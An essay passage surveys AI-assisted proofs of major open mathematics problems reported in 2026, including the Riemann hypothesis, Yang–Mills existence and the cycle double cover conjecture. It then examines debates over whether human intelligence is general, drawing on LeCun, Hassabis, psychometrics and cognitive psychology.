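Olympiad problems have known solutions that a strong student can find in an afternoon. Research problems were harder for these models. Rozhon (2025) gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems with little more than their statements and got a few results he considered nontrivial. In May 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues presented an agent that proposes proofs with a language model and checks them in Lean (The Brief, *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, 2026). According to Backlist, the agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about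 sequences of whole numbers (9%).

An early version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years, and OpenAI published the solutions on 1 August. The subjects included group theory, high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics (Slashdot). In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. That month's announcements ranged from the mathematics of waves to computing and physics (DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026)). Nobody had built a separate system for each of these fields, in the way that DeepMind had built one for geometry.

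Four of the year's best-known results differ greatly in length and in how much people contributed:

| Result | System | Announced in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Summer | 2 pages |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory | Unreleased OpenAI model | 26 October | 1,147 pages, or about 1 million lines of Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Levent Alpöge | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean, later cut to 76,000 |
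| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | 4 December | Main paper of 177 pages |

### The cycle double cover conjecture

The 12 edges of a cube form a graph. Each of the cube's six faces is bounded by a cycle (a closed loop) of four edges, and together these cycles use every edge exactly twice. The conjecture, about 50 years old, was that every graph without a bridge has such a collection of cycles. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut off part of the graph, so no cycle can include it.

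OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* starts from two older results. The first is that the conjecture only needs to be proved for graphs with three edges at every vertex. The second is that each edge can be labeled with three bits, not all zero, so that at every vertex each bit is 1 on an even number of edges, as with the labels 001, 010 and 011.

The proof replaces each label with a pair of three-bit strings that differ in exactly the places where the label has a 1. At the vertex above, the pairs could be:

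- 000 and 001 for the edge labelled 001
- 001 and 011 for the edge labelled 010
- 000 and 011 for the edge labelled 011

Each string that appears at this vertex appears twice. If this is true at every vertex, the edges whose pairs contain a given string, such as 000, form separate cycles. Every edge has two strings, so it lies on exactly two cycles.

Choosing the pairs is difficult because each edge must get the same pair at both ends. There are eight ways to choose the pairs at each vertex, or about 2 × 10^90 combinations for a graph with 100 vertices. But the conditions are linear equations, and the proof shows that they never contradict each other. A contradiction would require a certain count to be odd, but the count is even because it includes every edge twice, once at each end.

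In *The cycle double cover theorem*, Carmesin confirms that the proof is correct and lists several independent versions in Lean. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the model took just under an hour, with 64 agents working in parallel. Bloom praised the proof but criticised the lack of citations.

People supplied the prompt, which OpenAI published as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. In it, they told the model to assume that the conjecture was true and to spend at least eight hours on it. Most of the advice, such as pursuing several approaches and not telling most agents which one was the favourite, would suit any hard problem. Some of it was specific to this one, including a list of mistakes to look for. The prompt's 11 suggestions included flows, the type of labelling that the proof uses, but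 the prompt did not mention replacing labels with pairs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a simple series that mathematicians already understand. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting primes is never far wrong. For primes below a million, the formula gives about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies an error below 550.

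Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, traces the new proof to an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement about a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov set an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each solution counts as a zero ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

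Counting a zero several times depends on differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. He had been working on a simpler case that combined two ideas, one of them new, and he guided Claude to the corresponding case for primes. Claude then proposed that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or about 1,000 links for primes up to a million.

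The rest of the argument is fairly simple in outline, as *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) explains. The chains of lifts limit how large certain sums over primes can be on long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push a sum past this limit, so there are none. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either. Citing Michael Rubinstein's account of the proof, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes another central idea, which is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These requirements conflict, much as no positive number below 1,000 is divisible by 1,000.

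Alpöge's contribution was substantial. He had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he chose the approach. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was not an expert in some of the mathematics it used. In August, an Anthropic employee had simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. It failed, but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The failure suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, although Claude may also have improved in the meantime.

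The first version of the proof was far longer than necessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, shortened it to 76,000 lines within five days. It also reports that Alpöge was joking when he described a written version of more than 250,000 pages. A 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI, became public hours after Alpöge's, and mathematicians are still checking it.

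### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Mathematicians wanted a proof that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions without approximations. One approach is to replace space and time with a grid of points, where the calculations are well defined, and show that the results converge as the grid becomes finer.

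Tadeusz Balaban developed much of the necessary technique in the 1980s, and OpenAI's model built on his work. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten said that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thought ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The proof therefore seems to owe more to persistence and technical skill than to a new approach.

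People also had to work out what the model had proved. Five physicists reviewed the submission in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work.

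The physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Millennium Prize rules exclude this type of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Lean cannot check this objection, because it concerns how much of the prize problem the theorem settles. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

### The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions

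Topologists treat two shapes as the same if one can stretch into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also requires the match to be smooth, with no corners or creases. An exotic sphere matches an ordinary one only by the first standard. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, as MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts, but nobody knew whether any existed in four.

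OpenAI's model constructed shapes that are not smoothly the same as the ordinary sphere. To prove this about a shape, one can calculate an invariant, a quantity that no smooth change affects, and show that its value differs from the sphere's. The main paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, which came from the study of knots. The Lean proof reaches the same conclusion separately, using equations related to those of particle physics (IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*).

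The earlier mathematics is the easiest human contribution to identify. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford said the proof contained new ideas and relied partly on his own work, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). Alpöge had obtained similar results but decided not to publish them.

### How many problems AI has solved

Individual successes can mislead because companies choose which ones to announce. In August METR described the crude alternative of counting how many problems had been solved on lists that mathematicians drew up in advance, such as Hilbert's problems or Ben Green's 100 open problems.

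*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the six months before the post, during the wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. Mentions measure attention rather than difficulty, but ranking by them makes it harder for a company to fill the count with obscure problems.

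Among the top 300 problems in the count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI results were therefore not mainly counterexamples, although a machine that can try many cases might be suited to finding them.

One of the AI counterexamples is short enough to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch space near each point. The conjecture said that if this quantity is the same everywhere and not zero, other polynomials can reverse the formulas. In July Alpöge posted this counterexample, which he had found with Claude Fable (the formulas appear in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*):

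- first number: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second number: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third number: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the formulas send both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so they have no inverse. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem.

### Is this brute force with more computation?

Computation certainly helped. The agent that solved nine Erdős problems failed on 344 others. Each attempt cost a few hundred dollars, so at $300 per attempt, each solution cost nearly $12,000 with the failures included. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a much lower figure from OpenAI, about $2,000 for all ten of Astra's results. But this figure excludes the cost of training and of any problems Astra failed to solve.

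Brute force alone could not have produced these proofs. There are infinitely many graphs, so checking them one by one would never prove the cycle double cover conjecture. Trying every possible two-page text would be as hopeless as Levin's universal search.

The originality of the ideas is harder to judge. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the full proof used completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell whether the full proof was a conceptual breakthrough or mainly relied on existing techniques. Relying on existing techniques would not show that Claude lacks general intelligence, because human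 mathematicians also make a lot of progress by combining known techniques.

### Choosing the problem

People chose all four problems, and a good choice can provide useful information. OpenAI told the model to assume that the cycle double cover conjecture was true, which saved it from looking for counterexamples. The same instruction would have seriously hindered it on the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge also credited OpenAI's researchers with good taste in problems and said that some of their results had helped him see what would be possible next.

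However, a doctoral student often gets a problem from a supervisor and still gets credit for solving it. With 706 results in one release, it seems unlikely that people supplied the main idea for each.

The objection is stronger for inventing concepts and asking new questions, which mathematicians call theory building. This is close to what the ARC Prize organisers call the "invention gap". People posed all four problems and defined the terms used in them.

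### Is mathematics unusually suitable?

Proof checking gives mathematics a big advantage. A developer can reward a model for correct proofs millions of times without asking an expert to read them, and users can trust a proof that nobody understands. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes checks with several of these programs and a separate comparison to confirm that the theorem was the right one.

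Models do not always need a proof checker to find a proof. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its model had a proof of Yang–Mills existence in ordinary language on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. Astra also put its ten results into Lean only after finding them. In these cases Lean confirmed existing proofs, although checkable problems had probably been important in training.

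Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right because the model had found errors in the human solutions, so it could not have copied those answers from the experts.

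But these calculations were well defined, and this type of physics is mostly mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding has no official list of requirements, and the couple may not know what they want until they see it.

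## How general human intelligence is

The sceptic of 2013 assumed that people have a general way of solving problems and that computer programs lack one. If human intelligence is instead a collection of special methods, AI researchers would need only enough special algorithms and a way to choose between them to match people, not a single general algorithm.

### The LeCun and Hassabis dispute

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). His main example was chess, because playing it well takes a large search through possible moves and human memory is too small for that. In an interview, he added that people would not lose at chess to a $30 gadget if they had general intelligence (LeCun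 and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well at every possible problem. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain, like a Turing machine, could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

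The chess example shows that people are far from the best possible players, but the $30 gadget can only play chess. Generality is the range of things a system can learn, not how well it does at one of them. Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines is also a weak argument, because a cheap phone is universal in the same sense. His point about invention is stronger, since people invented chess and later built the gadget that beats them at it.

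### LeCun's counting argument

LeCun had given a more mathematical version years earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either on or off at any moment, and the brain has to learn a rule that answers "yes" or "no" to every pattern, such as whether it shows a cat. With two fibres there are four patterns. A rule can give either answer to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. The numbers grow extremely fast:

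| Fibres | Possible patterns | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | a number with about 3 × 10^301,029 digits |

A brain can learn only a tiny fraction of these rules. If it had 10^15 connections and each stored ten bits, it could be in at most 2^(10^16) different states, a number with only about 3 × 10^15 digits. LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized" and do not notice because they cannot imagine the tasks they are missing.

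The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to any computer anyone could build. Storing a typical rule would take 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of the rules are also of no interest, because nearly all the differences between them concern patterns of static that nobody will ever see. A person who saw ten new patterns a second for 80 years would see only about 25 billion. The argument rules out universal intelligence, which Hassabis had not claimed.

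LeCun's other thought experiment is more persuasive. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would no longer reach neighbouring neurons. Since neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to others nearby, he was sure that the child would never see as well as other people. He is probably right, which would mean that the visual cortex is specialised for the layout of the physical world.

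But people can use methods that their visual cortex could not learn. In this case, fibres that usually switch on together probably come from neighbouring points, so a programmer with a recording of the signals could work out the original order.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors proposed a different goal for AI research in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then call people general. People learn quickly within the range of tasks that mattered to their ancestors, but even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is bad at chess by computer standards. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, its limited time, memory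 and attention restrict it to a tiny share of possible problems.

The paper requires a definition of AI's goal to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and rejects the popular definitions of AGI:

| Definition | Objection |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because it covers every computable environment |
| Hassabis: doing pretty much any cognitive task that people can | Not consistent, because the human range is not general |
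| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not measurable, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing |

Its replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. The measure of progress is how quickly it learns.

The objection to Hassabis's definition assumes that "general" means "universal". People do not normally use the word this way. For example, nobody expects a general practitioner to perform heart surgery. SAI also has some of the faults of the definitions it replaces. Measuring how quickly a system learns still requires choosing the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify which tasks count as useful.

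They also argue that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that divides its resources among more tasks has less for each. For example, they write that the AI that folds proteins, such as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, should not be the one that folds laundry. This argument is weaker when tasks have a lot in common, because what a system learns for one then helps with the others. The chess program Stockfish still plays far better than any language model, but general-purpose models have gone well beyond DeepMind's specialised geometry program in mathematics. They allow for such cases by saying that a general model may succeed by developing specialised parts inside itself, which may be true but makes their claim difficult to disprove.

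SAI is close to what most people would call general intelligence, so the disagreement with Hassabis is smaller than it sounds. At Davos in January, he too listed learning from a few examples and learning continuously among the abilities AI still lacked (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

### The g factor

Psychologists have their own evidence for general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single general factor, which he called *g*. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* calls the pattern one of the best-established findings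 in psychology, but notes that researchers still disagree about what *g* is.

The correlations do not prove that a general ability exists. If every test has a correlation of 0.7 with *g* and nothing else connects the tests, any two of them have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But the mind could instead have 100 small, unrelated abilities, with each test using a random 50 of them. Two tests would then share 25 abilities on average, half of what each one uses, so their correlation would be about 0.5. Each test would also have a correlation of about 0.7 with the total of all 100 abilities. A psychologist with only the scores could not tell the two cases apart, although the second involves no general ability.

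The second explanation is sampling theory. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* lists several objections to it. For example, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should use nearly the same abilities, but the correlation between them is often only modest. The paper also criticises *g*, because a century of research has not produced agreement on where it comes from. In a newer version of sampling theory, which *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* favours, some processes are used in far more tests than others, and *g* is a statistical result of this overlap between tests.

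Abilities may also help each other grow, which psychologists call mutualism. A larger vocabulary could make it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments is a good way to learn words. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, researchers studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about 18 months apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted these results better than a single general factor did, though an observational study cannot fully exclude other causes, such as good schools.

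Even if *g* is a real property of brains, it describes differences between people rather than how any one person thinks. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that the usual theory treats *g* as a description of how individuals think. If a hundred laptops were tested on chess, video editing and spreadsheets, those with faster processors would tend to do better at all three. The scores would show a strong general factor even though each laptop used a separate program for each task.

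### A module for catching cheats?

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, think the mind contains a great many specialized programs. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A desert ant uses dedicated intelligence when it keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest while wandering in search of food, then walks home in a straight line. Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can improvise, but think most human behaviour comes from dedicated programs for things like learning grammar, choosing a mate and avoiding bad food.

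Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students tested got it right. Nearly half chose A and 4.

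People do much better if the rule is about fairness. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people know to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though the logic is the same as in ordinary versions of the task. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that 5–30% of people solve ordinary versions and 65–80% solve versions that involve looking for cheats. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because people also do well with unfamiliar rules, such as one requiring a facial tattoo in return for cassava root.

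People even give the logically wrong answer when that answer would catch a cheat. Suppose a homeowner promises, "If you mow my lawn, I'll give you $50." The promise is broken only if someone mows the lawn and doesn't get the money. But people looking for dishonest workers check those who took the money and those who didn't mow.

In one of their experiments, Cosmides and colleagues told students about a tribe whose members had to tie a piece of red volcanic rock round their ankle before doing something. They changed only a few words between versions, and gave each version to 25 students:

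| When the rock was required | Students who chose the right cards |
|---|---|
| Going out at night | 20 (80%) |
| Staying home at night | 13 (52%) |
| Taking out the garbage | 11 (44%) |

Students like going out at night, so somebody who broke the rule in the first version would get a benefit without meeting the condition for it. The researchers concluded that the mind has a system for detecting cheats, not a general ability to reason about permission. But the groups were small, and the difference between the first two versions was only seven students. Even for the garbage rule, which had nothing to do with cheating, the share of right answers was higher than the 5–30% for ordinary rules, so something besides cheat detection was probably helping.

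Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, argue that people hardly reason about the cards and instead choose the ones that seem relevant once they have understood the rule. A rule about vowels and even numbers makes people think of vowels and even numbers, while a rule about drinking age makes them think of underage drinkers. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, tested this by giving the same people different versions of the task. By changing the context, they could get people to give either the usual wrong answer or the right one for the same rule, whether people were checking if the rule was true or if anyone had broken it.

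*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the subject of a problem affects language models' reasoning too, including on the selection task. This is another reason for caution, because language models did not evolve to catch cheats, so a system can show this pattern without an inherited module. But they learned from human text and may have picked up the pattern from people.

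The best evidence for the module may be that the fairness version takes so little effort. In the experiments for *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, having to remember something else at the same time made people worse at an ordinary version but not at the fairness version. This suggests a fast, specialised process, but it does not show whether evolution or experience produced it. The dispute is also partly about what "module" means. *Modularity in cognition* explains that evolutionary psychologists use the word for any part of the mind with a special function, while the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made the term popular, defined it much more strictly.

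### What chess masters remember

Some special methods are certainly learned, because they are too recent to have evolved. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon (one of the inventors of the General Problem Solver) showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. On their first attempts at positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces from memory, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master lost nearly all of this advantage.

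The master did not have an unusually good memory in general. Years of practice had taught him to recognise common groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, so he could remember one group instead of five or six pieces. Simon later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 of these patterns. Fernand Gobet and Simon combined 13 studies in 1996 and found that masters do have a small advantage in remembering random positions, probably because a few familiar patterns occur by chance.

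Another experiment followed such a skill from the beginning. K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) had a student practise repeating random digits. At first he could remember seven, like most people. After about 230 hours of practice, he could remember 79. A keen runner, he had taught himself to treat groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a world record for the mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

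The student invented this method himself for a task he had never practised, using knowledge from a different domain. But the resulting skill was as narrow as a task-specific program. Being able to remember 79 digits didn't even help him remember letters.

### Does training transfer?

If practice improved a general ability, training in one skill should help with others. Many companies have sold brain-training games in that hope, and many schools have taught chess to improve children's mathematics.

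In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for children, with over 5,000 participants. Children who had lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on school and reasoning tests than other children, enough to move an average child from the 50th to the 63rd percentile. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new and interesting activity, so excitement or extra attention could have caused the improvement.

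Sala, Gobet and four colleagues (2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses on memory training, video games, music and chess. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tests, but the effects on more distant skills, such as reasoning and language, were small at best. These effects disappeared once the researchers corrected for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

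School is a partial exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people, using events such as changes in the school-leaving age to separate the effect of education from the tendency of brighter children to stay in school longer. Each extra year of school raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points. But school teaches reading, arithmetic and many other widely useful methods rather than a single skill.

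People often fail to use what they know. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of people thought of this. Of those who had just read a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress along several roads, about 30% solved the problem. When the researchers suggested that the story might help, the figure rose to around 75%. Most people could apply the method to a new domain, but many needed a hint to do so.

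### A general method, new methods or culture?

People have some general methods. An adult can listen to the rules of an unfamiliar card game and start playing within minutes, or work out a game without instructions, as the human testers of ARC-AGI-3 did. But these methods are weak. They often fail on a four-card reasoning problem, and they rarely produce expert performance without practice.

A fixed collection of evolved methods would not explain what people can do either. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a special system for reading, yet most readers develop a small area in the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, suggests that people apply abilities that evolved for physical and social problems to abstract subjects through metaphor, as when they talk about prices rising and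 falling as if they were objects. Cosmides and Tooby also think improvisation could come from combining many special programs with a system that tracks when each piece of information applies. For example, a hunter has to remember that a waterhole is dry this month without concluding that waterholes are always dry.

The most convincing difference between people and a large collection of programs is therefore that people can build new specialized methods. This ability requires something general, because whatever the digit student used to invent his method was not specific to digits. In this respect people are more like AlphaZero's learning algorithm than its trained chess network, except that one brain can keep what it learns about chess, reading and driving.

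But most people invent very few of the methods they use. They learn long division from a teacher, and it would be much harder without the numerals that Indian mathematicians developed over centuries. General intelligence can't always replace knowledge that took generations to collect. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in a part of the Australian outback where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had tried to live on nardoo, a local fern, and may have poisoned themselves because they didn't know how to prepare it properly. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him.

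The proofs of the theorems on the sceptic's list also depended on culture. The sceptic wanted a single algorithm that could prove all six theorems, but no mathematician completed the proof of more than one. The classification of finite simple groups took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages, and those who finished the other proofs had spent years specialising and relied on the work of others.
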